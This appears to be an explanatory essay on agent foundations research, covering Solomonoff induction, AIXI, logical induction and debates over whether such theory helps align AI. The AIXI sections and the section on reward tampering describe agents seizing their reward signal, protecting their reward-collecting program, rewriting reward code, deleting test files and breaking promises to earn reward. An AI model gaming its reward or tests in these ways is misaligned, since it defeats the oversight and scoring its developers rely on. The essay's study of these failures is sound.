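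In a comment on Rice's post, David Manheim objected that every extra level loses accuracy, however precise the theory. He thought precise theories were better because people can work out how large the loss is. For a car travelling at 30 metres a second, mass times velocity understates the true momentum by about five parts in a thousand trillion, so an engineer can ignore the error. Manheim argued that economists do better with a model of perfectly rational buyers than with a more realistic psychological model, because they have some idea how wrong the rational model is. Nobody can yet say how errors in the psychological model add up across a whole market.

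Manheim's account is better, but it doesn't show that MIRI's theories apply to machine learning. To apply a theory of ideal agents to a neural network, someone would have to measure how far the network departs from the ideal and then prove how much that departure matters. Such a result would be a guarantee with testable conditions, and neither side of the debate could cite one.

Another commenter thought Rice had framed the question wrongly. The commenter assumed that mainstream researchers will complete a body of work R₁ before anyone builds advanced AI, and defined R₂ as the smallest addition that would make the resulting AI aligned. Safety researchers, the commenter argued, should work on whatever is most likely to be in R₂. On this view, agent foundations could be the best choice even if it never led to a complete design. This is a sensible way to choose a project, but it depends on guesses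 about R₂ that nobody can check in advance.

### Theory without experiments

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) reopened the argument by explaining why he never feels the need to run an experiment. Powerful agents don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for study, and he thinks existing models don't display what he wants to understand. In his view, researchers already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and only need to work out what follows from them. He compared his field to the theory of computation, where Turing's 1936 paper didn't depend on experiments and theorists worked out much of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer.

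The longest reply came from a critic who accused Altair of looking only at successes. The critic argued that most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use, and that computation may be unusually easy to formalise. The critic also pointed out that humans and current AI models are both agents to some degree. If a theory doesn't apply to either, there is little reason to expect it to apply to the first very powerful AI, and only observation can show how far a given system behaves like an agent. Another commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, whose subject matter also makes it impossible to test by experiment.

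Altair answered that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for ways to apply his theory once it makes strong claims. After about three years he didn't yet have a theory that made such claims, and he thought it might take a few more. A commenter recalled that Turing had been trying to settle a question in pure mathematics, not to build better computers, and Altair admitted that he wasn't sure. If the commenter is right, Turing's case shows that abstract work can turn out to be useful, but not that theorists can aim at a practical goal and reach it without experiments.

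One participant offered a result from a real system. He had predicted that language models would, without special training, be reasonably good at forecasting the kind of sequences Solomonoff induction deals with, and tests apparently confirmed this. He called the connection very loose. The result also concerns something models can do, whereas Dewey had asked for a problem that theory helped to explain or fix.

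Ngo joined the discussion to say that he had changed his mind and now held a view very close to the realism about rationality that he had criticised in 2018.

### MIRI's change of strategy and Ngo's retrospectives

By then MIRI had moved in the opposite direction. *MIRI's Approach*, an early statement of its strategy, describes MIRI as specialising almost entirely in technical research and choosing its researchers for skill in mathematics and computer science. In 2018 MIRI began to keep new research private by default because it feared speeding up AI development. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication before research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. MIRI still held that safe AI needs better theory, but it had given up the claim that Shah had rejected, that the research could succeed in time.

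In August 2026 Ngo, by then an agent foundations researcher himself, published two retrospectives on the alignment field. In the first, he argued that the field had given up on scientific understanding in favour of engineering, and that Open Philanthropy was partly to blame. In 2017 the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. Ngo accused Dewey of deferring to AI researchers who didn't yet take advanced AI seriously. This is a reasonable complaint about Dewey's use of expert opinion, but it doesn't answer his point about the missing applications.

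In the second retrospective, *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) proposed a different use for the theory. Paul Christiano used the term "prosaic AI" for advanced AI that developers build without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo thinks the prediction that this would be possible has proved correct. But he argues that both Christiano and MIRI treated a deep understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build aligned AI from scratch. Ngo wants to use that understanding to align neural networks that developers have built without it.

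This is a better aim than designing a new kind of AI, because it ties the theory to systems that exist. But the theory still has to cross the gap that Shah and Manheim described, and Ngo gave no example of a result that had done so. The work he most admires includes decision theory and proofs that certain programs will cooperate after reading each other's code. He conceded that nobody had yet built on these in ways that made their depth obvious.

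Some of the criticism came from people close to the field. An early contributor to the work on cooperating programs described agent foundations as an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AI that companies are now developing. Wei Dai thought Ngo was too easy on MIRI, which around 2013 had planned to build a self-improving AI with a very small team. Ngo replied that the plan failed gracefully because its first step was to solve agent foundations. Another reader asked what insight into agents could improve alignment without also making AI more capable. Ngo said he had intuitions about this but had yet to explain them.

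Critics also disputed his view of how science and engineering depend on each other. One said that steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics. Another answered that James Watt's engine had drawn on Joseph Black's research into heat, but added that Black was more of an experimenter than a theorist in the modern sense. Neither account gives much support to developing theory without experiments.

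Jan Kulveit, of the research group ACS, said that in early 2023 his group thought of several ways to make language models more capable, but chose not to publish them and kept working on the theory of agents made up of other agents. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. His account gives some support to a possibility Dewey had allowed for, that the theory has few applications because few people have been able to work on it for long. Resolution's funding will make that explanation easier to test.

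### When AI supplies the proofs

AI systems can now prove hard theorems, which removes one of the traditional limits on this kind of research. Retraction Watch reported that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had worked through about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check.

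Someone had already formulated those problems before the model received them. In agent foundations, finding the right problem is most of the work, and Altair says that theorists discard even more ideas before they reach a theorem than after. One reader of his post remarked that an empty Python terminal does whatever its user types, so in a sense it is already a "corrigible" AI, one that accepts correction. Theorists obviously want something else, but the reader found it hard to say what the terminal lacks. An AI prover could quickly show that the terminal satisfies a proposed definition of corrigibility, which would save a theorist from spending months on a bad definition. Somebody would still have to think of a better one, and checking a proof does not establish that its definitions describe anything real.

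Theorists have so far had mixed results using AI in their research. One theorist, who works with David Lorell, described their experience in the discussion under *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026. They tried to use a language model for something about once a day, and found the models good at finding known results and sometimes able to combine a few into a dense but simple proof, but "almost always useless" for anything novel. When asked later about newer models, the pair had found them better at the same tasks but were still testing them on new theory. By October, *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a project that Ngo mentored on conflicts between a person's present and future selves, acknowledged substantial AI help with its mathematics.

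When proofs are easy to produce, it also becomes more important to judge which results are worth having, and AI is much weaker at this. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of ideas for safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Guessing at random on 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little. But the newer models, which are much better at mathematics, showed no sign of judging research better.

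## Solomonoff induction and AIXI as standards of ideal reasoning

Solomonoff induction and AIXI, the two existing theories Dewey considered, are good test cases for his challenge. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, is a general method for predicting how a sequence will continue. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to AIXI, an agent that both predicts and chooses actions. Nobody can run either one, but theorists use both as standards of reasoning to compare with reasoners that do run.

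### Prediction with every possible program

Suppose a predictor sees a string of binary digits, *x*, and has to say how likely the next digit is to be 1. Solomonoff's method considers every program that could have produced the string. A program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of *x* is the total weight of the programs that would print it:

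*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

The probability that the next digit is 1 is *M*(*x*1) / *M*(*x*), where *x*1 means *x* followed by a 1. If only two programs matched the data so far, and they were 10 and 12 bits long, the shorter would have four times the weight. The method would give an 80% probability to whatever the shorter program printed next. It discards any program that prints a wrong digit, as Bayes' rule requires.

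Solomonoff proved a limit on this predictor's errors 14 years later, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the proof as the key justification for using the method on long, simple sequences. Take a random source whose prior weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which roughly means that a 100-bit program can calculate its probabilities. At each step, subtract the true probability of a 1 from the predicted one and square the difference. Over an endless sequence, the expected total of these squares is at most

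½ × 100 × ln 2 ≈ 35.

*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) states the bound in this form. Other works give 69 for the same source because they count the error on 0 as well as the error on 1.

The proof starts from the fact that the source is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, so *M* gives every string at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the source gives it. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities never exceeds 100 ln 2, or about 69. On average, that logarithm is a sum with one term for each prediction, and each term is at least twice the squared error. So the squared errors add up to at most about 35 on average, and the predictor can be off by 0.1 or more only about 3,500 times on average, however long the sequence runs. If a 100-bit program produces the digits without randomness, the predictor guesses wrong at most 100 times, because each wrong guess eliminates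 at least half of the remaining weight.

No computer, however large, can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, because some programs run forever without printing another digit and no general procedure can identify them all. Strictly, the method needs more than unlimited computing power. But a large enough computer could run a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a fixed number of steps. As those limits rise, its predictions approach those of the full method.

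The choice of programming language also matters, because a program that is short in one language can be long in another. Suppose translating between two languages takes 1,000 bits. A source that needs a 100-bit program in one language may then need 1,100 bits in the other, which raises the bound from 35 to 381. Neth (2022) explains the standard reply in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, which is that the priors for different languages converge as data accumulate. This is less reassuring for someone with 200 observations than it would be over an endless sequence.

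*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) still gives a good reason to treat Solomonoff induction as a standard. It proves that another predictor can beat an idealised version of the method only to the extent that information about the data is built into that predictor.

### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI interacts with its environment in turns. It takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are programs that read the actions and print the observations and rewards. To choose an action, it discards every program that conflicts with its history and weights the others by length, as before. It uses those weights to work out how likely each observation and reward would be after each possible action. It then calculates

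value of action *a* = average, over what might follow, of (reward + value of the best next action),

and repeats the calculation for each next action until it reaches a fixed horizon. This is Shannon's backward calculation for chess, with an average over possible environments in place of Black's best reply.

For example, suppose the two programs from earlier, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, now describe a machine with two buttons. Both programs predict a reward of 0.5 for the left button. For the right button, the shorter program predicts 0 and the longer one predicts 1. With one turn left, AIXI presses the left button, because 0.5 is more than the 0.2 it expects from the right. With ten turns left, it tries the right button first. If the reward is 1, AIXI can keep pressing that button for a total of 10. If the reward is 0, it can switch to the left button for a total of 4.5. The expected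 total is 5.6, compared with 5 for pressing left every time. AIXI explores without a separate rule telling it to, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents this as one of the attractions of the definition.

Yudkowsky (2015) compared AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics, which is unrealistic but useful to understand before anything more complicated. AIXI is fully defined, so theorists can work out how such an agent would behave, and some of that behavior is bad.

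### Seizing the reward

AIXI maximises its reward, a number it receives through an input channel. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what happens if such an agent can alter that channel. They imagined a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that changes the agent's observations in any way the agent chooses. An agent that maximises reward will set the box to show a reward of 1 forever.

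The agent needs to be confident enough that the box exists. Let *P* be that probability and *r* the average reward it would expect from honest work if there is a box. Using the box is worth more than *P*. Ignoring it is worth less than *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would get the maximum reward whenever there is no box. So the agent will use the box once

*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

If honest work earns a reward of 0.6, the agent switches by the time *P* passes 71%. More computing power would only let the agent find the box sooner.

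Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of agent, each with access to a box that lets it control its own observations. Like the reward-maximiser, an agent built to reach a goal uses the box if the goal depends on its observations. An agent built to predict its inputs uses it too, because it can feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, since data it invented would teach it nothing about the outside world. When they also let the environment rewrite the agent's code, the ideal reward-maximiser behaved, in a simple case, like an agent whose only aim was to survive, because it already had the maximum reward and only needed to protect the program collecting it.

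Other theorists proposed repairs. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, suggested that an agent should value states of the world, as described by its learned model, instead of signals read directly from its inputs. Such an agent has no reason to fool its own sensors, but somebody has to identify which states in the model it should value. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes BoMAI, a variant of AIXI designed not to seize its reward. Its designers hoped that engineers could copy the relevant features once they had a general AI that could run in practice.

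### An agent outside its own world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI, which is separate from its environment, to someone playing a video game, who can lose the game but can't be damaged by it. This separation leaves out physical dangers such as the falling anvil. It also leaves out worlds that contain a second AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, because AIXI considers only environments that a program can generate, and no program can generate AIXI's own behaviour. The proof of the error bound assumed that the true source was in the mixture. That assumption is false here, so the guarantee no longer holds.

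Wyeth and Hutter tested the most obvious repair, predicting the agent's actions and observations together as a single sequence. In an extremely simple environment where the reward always equals the action just taken, the repaired predictor never settles on this rule for some sequences of actions. Their proof lets an adversary choose those actions, and they do not know whether the agent would ever choose them itself. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to one fixes the problem in environments without randomness.

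Wyeth and Hutter prefer an earlier fix from MIRI, which gives the agent and its possible environments access to a "reflective oracle", a mathematical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. This lets an agent reason about a world containing other agents as powerful as itself, and a program can approach one such oracle in the limit. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) continues this work. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so Wyeth and Hutter can't say how it would treat the chance to improve itself. It also doesn't show how a reasoner with limited time should judge unproved mathematics, which is the problem that logical induction addresses. All of this work is theoretical, and none of it has yet produced a method for building or testing an AI system.

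### Optimal according to which prior?

A predictor can recover from a bad choice of programming language because it sees the right answer whatever it predicted. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never discover that its prior was wrong. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) used this difference to prove that AIXI can behave almost arbitrarily badly.

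A prior can keep AIXI following a computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, if one hypothesis in the mixture has enough weight. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after any departure. If the prior gives this hypothesis ten times the weight of everything else, and total reward is measured from 0 to 1, the agent expects at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from pressing the right button. It therefore keeps pressing left as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Pressing left never provides evidence against the hypothesis, so the agent stays 91% sure of it indefinitely. Developers sometimes deliberately penalise a language model for departing from a policy it has imitated, but AIXI's penalty is imaginary and results only from the choice of programming language used to define the prior.

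The prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it meets the formal requirement. Leike and Hutter also showed that every policy is "Pareto optimal" over these environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in one, so Pareto optimality can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. They concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory", though adding a separate drive to explore can reduce the problem. The button example above worked because its prior was reasonable.

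### The malign-prior argument

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that some of the programs in Solomonoff's mixture could contain intelligent beings who would try to manipulate whoever used it. Xu (2020) gives a fuller version of the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so a short program that simulates a whole universe can carry a lot of weight. Xu estimates that about 16 bytes might be enough to specify Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules), a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading an output from the grid.

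Beings who evolved in such a universe might work out that people elsewhere make decisions using Solomonoff's prior. If they controlled the cells that supply the program's output, they could make accurate predictions for years and then make a false one when an important decision depended on it. The plan would not add to the program's length, because the beings would come up with it themselves.

Their program would have to compete with one that describes our universe and specifies where in it the data come from. Xu guesses that it takes at least a megabyte to single out an important decision made with this prior. The manipulators would target such decisions, so their program might not need to specify much of this information.

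The error bound doesn't rule this out, because it limits the total error but not when errors occur. One completely wrong prediction adds only 1 to the total, and the bound for a 100-bit source is about 35.

Some critics object that manipulators with different aims would cancel each other out. Xu answers that the simplest universe might hold most of the weight, or that rivals could each intervene at random 1% of the time. Another objection is that the manipulators have limited computing power, yet must predict people who use a method that needs unlimited computing power. In the discussion *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a critic says the argument works only if understanding the prior well enough to control it takes much less computing power than using it. Someone replies that problems commonly have both slow and fast solutions, which is true but doesn't establish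 that this problem has a fast one.

Cole Wyeth used to reject Christiano's malign prior argument because he thought that if correct reasoning implies we are probably in a simulation, we should believe it, and nobody has been manipulated. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) partly retracts this objection because Solomonoff induction does not assume that its user is a thinking being or a computer. Under the prior, the data might even come from inside a star. The program that correctly describes the data's source therefore needs extra bits to specify that they come from a robot or a brain. A program containing manipulators can save those bits, because manipulators would only target worlds that contain decision-makers. The weakness therefore arises because Solomonoff induction does not treat the agent as part of the world.

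Wyeth still doubts that the prior is malign in practice. The other universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, have plenty of computing power and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. Each important moment that passes without interference also counts against the hypothesis. He isn't sure the question matters for alignment at all.

One commenter on Wyeth's post preferred to avoid the issue by limiting the length and running time of the programs. Another answered that the time limit would probably exclude any full simulation of our universe. The search might instead find a program that is itself an efficient general predictor, and the error bound does not rule out that program having its own aims. This version of the problem is closer to machine learning, where training also searches for programs that predict well, but it no longer involves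 beings in other universes. Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks that the argument depends little on the details of Solomonoff induction.

Nobody has turned the malign-prior argument into a theorem, and Xu's byte counts are guesses. The argument is a reason to distrust a predictor whose guarantee covers only its total error, but developers can't use it to estimate how likely the problem is in a neural network.

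### Training networks towards the ideal

The theory has had more practical use as a guide to generating training data. If each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random, a network that minimises its prediction loss learns to predict like a Bayesian whose prior probability for each source is the probability of drawing it. Training on the output of randomly chosen programs should therefore push a network towards Solomonoff's method. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained several types of network to predict the output.

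Larger networks generally predicted better, and all of them beat a loose estimate of how well Solomonoff induction would do. In a separate test, the largest transformer matched the best possible predictions on simpler sources, where researchers can calculate those predictions. Training on the random programs also made transformers slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks they had not trained on, such as reversing strings. But transformers did badly on sequences four times as long as those in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues could not guarantee that any of their networks was close to universal.

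Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, later calculated how much it matters if a network falls short. Let η be the number of bits by which its total loss exceeds the ideal predictor's, averaged over the training sources, and let *w* be the prior weight of one particular source. On that source, the ideal predictor's error grows with log(1/*w*). The network's error can grow with

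log(1/*w*) + η/*w*.

If η is 0.001 and the source has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the first term is 20 and the second is about 1,000. If the weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the second term exceeds 10²⁷, which makes the guarantee useless. Li and Teng also proved that errors this large are possible. A network can fail completely after an opening that almost never occurs in training, because such a failure hardly affects its average loss. But the extra error averaged over all the sources is only proportional to η.

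This partly meets Manheim's demand for a theory that measures its own inaccuracy. It explains how a model can do well on benchmarks and still fail badly on rare tasks, and it supports adding artificial data for tasks that are important but rare. Developers still can't fully test its conditions, because calculating η requires the ideal predictor's loss, which can be computed only for simple artificial sources.

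Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that researchers now regularly bring up the theory when they try to explain deep learning. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) disputes that ordinary language models approximate Solomonoff induction, arguing that a model can predict text well by learning its statistical patterns. Good prediction alone therefore doesn't show that the model weights hypotheses by program length. This objection is sound, but it doesn't affect Li and Teng's theorem, which applies to a predictor regardless of how it works inside.

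### Reward tampering in language models

Language models now sometimes do what Ring and Orseau described. In 2024 Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game, and some of the models went on to rewrite the code that calculated their reward, which nobody had trained them to do. They did so in fewer than 1% of runs, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), but further training against gaming did not eliminate the behavior. The review cautions that such a series of environments might never arise in normal training.

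A newer experiment, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a model acts on its beliefs about what earns reward. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. They trained copies on invented documents about what the grader, the program that scores answers, rewards. The late version broke an explicit promise in 87% of runs when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke its promise in about 87% of runs before training on any documents, so the notable result is the drop to 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

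Other models rarely interfere with their scores. In *EvilGenie* (2025), only one of three commercial coding agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed or deleted the test file. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that models exploited flaws at rates ranging from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

A supporter of the theory can fairly say it predicted this. Ring and Orseau published their argument years before anyone could run these experiments, and they identified the cause as an objective defined on the agent's inputs. They also distinguished doing a task badly from taking over the signal that measures it. In their inequality, the agent's behaviour depends on what it believes about a shortcut, and Højmark and colleagues found that beliefs about the grader had a growing effect as training went on. This is at least part of the example Dewey asked for.

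A sceptic can answer that AIXI seizes its reward because Hutter defined it as an agent that maximises reward. Training a network with rewards does not necessarily make reward its goal, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, so the theory leaves out how training shapes a network's goals, which is what matters most in practice. It also can't explain why one model cheats and another doesn't. AIXI cheats because it understands its situation very well, but some failures have a different cause. When Çağatan and Zhao trained language models in simple grid worlds, the models explored too little, so they settled on the first strategy that earned a high reward and never found the safe one.

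The sceptic is right that the theory supplies little detail, but a warning can be useful without predicting how often a failure will occur. Ring and Orseau identified a failure in advance, though they did not give developers a way to measure or prevent it. Højmark and colleagues' test does not depend on AIXI's equations, and Anthropic did not need a theory of ideal agents to deal with its password-guessing models.

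## Logical induction as a standard for beliefs about mathematics

Solomonoff induction covers uncertainty about what a reasoner will observe next. People can also be uncertain about facts that no observation would settle, such as the result of a calculation they haven't finished. Theorists call this logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer program that computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Someone who has read the program has all the information they need to find the answer and lacks only the time to do the calculation.

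Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about statements that can be proved. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is in fact a 7. The statement "this digit is a 7" then follows from any true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain about the digit. The same is true of every provable statement, however long its proof, so a reasoner who obeyed the rules perfectly would have to know every theorem already. This condition is called logical omniscience.

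Theorists have known about the problem since at least 1950. Some proposed enforcing the rule only after someone has proved that A implies B, but that leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof, when a reasoner with limited time needs them.

### A market in mathematical statements

A traditional argument for the rules of probability uses bets. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 60% chance to no rain. A bookmaker can sell them two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and get back $1 either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and hold that rational beliefs should never allow one. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem can also take money from anyone who has not yet proved it, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is completely safe.

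Garrabrant and colleagues solved this by limiting the bookmaker's computing power. They treat each mathematical statement as an asset that pays $1 if true and nothing if false. The asset's price, between 0 and 1, is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Each day the reasoner publishes new prices, and a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. A trader is a program that reads the prices and places orders. It is efficient if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

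A trader's success depends on the value of its holdings under every assignment of truth values to statements that the proofs so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, for example, a trader could buy one share a day. It would risk a few dollars until the proof appeared and then make 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of two statements is true, but not which one, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents. A trader that knows nothing else about either statement can buy one share of each for a total of 50 cents, and the two shares together are worth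 at least $1.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also found an algorithm that meets this criterion. It starts from a list that includes every efficient trader. No general procedure can determine which programs are efficient, so the list pairs each program with each possible time limit, and a program that overruns its limit makes no trade that day.

On day *n*, the algorithm merges the orders of the first *n* traders into one combined trader. It uses copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could take a copy's losses past its budget. The copy of trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars gets a weight of 2^(−*k*−*b*). The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the combined trader can never lose more than that.

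The algorithm then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true. Its gains over all days therefore total less than $1. If any trader on the list could exploit the prices, the combined trader would hold a fixed fraction of that trader's winnings and lose at most $2 on everything else, so its own gains would also be unlimited. That would contradict the $1 limit, so no trader on the list can exploit the prices.

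Suitable prices exist because the rules require traders to change their orders smoothly as prices change. If the combined trader would buy at one price and sell at a higher one, then it does neither at some price in between. Without this rule, some statements would have no stable price, such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". At any price below 50 cents the statement is true and traders buy it, and at 50 cents or more it is false and they sell. When orders change smoothly, traders buy less as the price approaches 50 cents, so the price can settle near there. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, extends the argument to many statements at once. It proves that the prices exist but doesn't show how to find them, so the algorithm tries lists of prices until one works.

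A large enough computer could run all of this, so logical induction, unlike Solomonoff induction, is an unlimited-computing solution in the full sense.

### A distant digit of pi

Each day, a market prices a new statement of the form "this digit of π is a 7", always about a digit too far along for anyone to calculate in time. If the opening prices stay near 15 cents, a trader can sell one share at a time, collecting 15 cents for each and eventually paying out $1 on about one in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents a share. If it limits its unsettled bets, its possible losses stay limited while its profits keep growing. If the opening prices stay near 5 cents, a trader can profit by buying instead. The opening prices of successive statements must therefore approach 10 cents. When the theorem prover reaches a digit, the price of the statement about it moves to $1 or to nothing.

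The proof assumes that no efficient method, even one that can see the market's prices, can pick out digits that are more or less likely than average to be 7s. If π had a pattern that an efficient program could detect, a trader could profit from it until the prices reflected it.

### What logical inductors learn, and how slowly

Most of the other results have similar proofs, which show that if the prices had a certain flaw, some trader could exploit it. Each statement's price converges to 1 if the statement is provable, to 0 if it is disprovable, and to a value in between if the axioms leave it open. These limiting prices obey the laws of probability.

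Prices can also become accurate long before a proof is found. Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but this can be proved only one input at a time, by running the program. For large enough *n*, a logical inductor gives a probability near 1 to "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" by day *n*, even if running the program would take until day 2^*n*. Its separate probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 add up to about 1, even when it cannot predict which is correct. Inductors also learn their own current probabilities, and come to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones.

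Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal". They did not calculate it because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries prices. There is also no way to direct the algorithm towards a particular question.

It is also impossible to calculate in general how long a provable statement's price will take to get close to 1. The price of an unprovable statement settles below 1, so someone who could calculate the waiting time could use it to decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can do this. The limit applies to every logical inductor.

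### From beliefs to choices

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions. An agent could use those probabilities to pick the action with the highest expected reward, but they don't reliably predict what would follow from an action the agent is almost certain not to take. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, start from choices instead. They describe their theory as partly inspired by *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the logical induction paper.

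Their agent faces a series of choices and sees only the reward for the option it takes. It considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. It also states how much it expects to earn. To count as rational, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. It must also keep testing any hypothesis that repeatedly promises more than the agent expects. It can keep rejecting that hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

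An auction before each choice can achieve this. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money, but a small allowance lets it bid again later.

Suppose an agent faces a series of choices, each between a fixed payment and a bet that pays $1 if some distant binary digit of π is a 1. Standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit, which doesn't help an agent that can't do so. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed payment and promises exactly that amount. Taking the payment always yields what was promised, so the agent can't keep expecting less. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises slightly under 50 cents, and the bet pays at least that much on average. The agent must therefore expect at least the larger of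 the two promised amounts, and since it may not overestimate, it must earn that much. An agent that cannot predict the digits can do this only by learning to take the fixed payment when it is above 50 cents and the bet when it is below.

The theory also covers an offer that leads to a contradiction for a logically omniscient agent. One option pays 50 cents, and the other pays $1 if the agent's own program would choose the 50 cents, and nothing otherwise. An omniscient agent would know its choice in advance and would then prefer whichever option it had not chosen. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to take the 50 cents.

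When two of these agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, they can learn to cooperate. But they can also settle on almost any other outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee for themselves, so the theory doesn't predict cooperation.

The auction takes far less computation than a search through lists of prices. An agent that considers every hypothesis computable within some time limit needs only a slightly looser limit itself. The agent's guarantees still apply only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues left open whether anyone could use the theory to build better real systems.

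### Arbitrage against language models

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to real forecasters. It evaluates predictions about events that are years away. Because the outcomes aren't known yet, the paper checks whether the predictions are consistent with each other. It scores each set of related predictions by arbitrage, the profit a trader could be sure of making from them.

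For an event and its opposite, with predicted probabilities *p* and *q*, the guaranteed profit in dollars is

−2 ln( √(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*) ).

The formula assumes that prices shift as the trader buys and sells, which limits the profit. If a model gives 60% to each side of a two-party election, the trader makes about 4 cents. Predictions of 50% and 60% yield 1 cent, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. Predictions of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they yield nearly 6 cents because an error of that size matters more when one probability is close to zero.

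Paleka and colleagues used ten kinds of check. One tested whether rewording a question changed the answer, and another tested whether the probability of A times the probability of B given A equalled the probability of both. They took 242 questions from two forecasting websites and 1,000 from news articles, then had a language model write the related questions. They tested eight models, most of them on 5,000 sets of questions, and asked each question separately.

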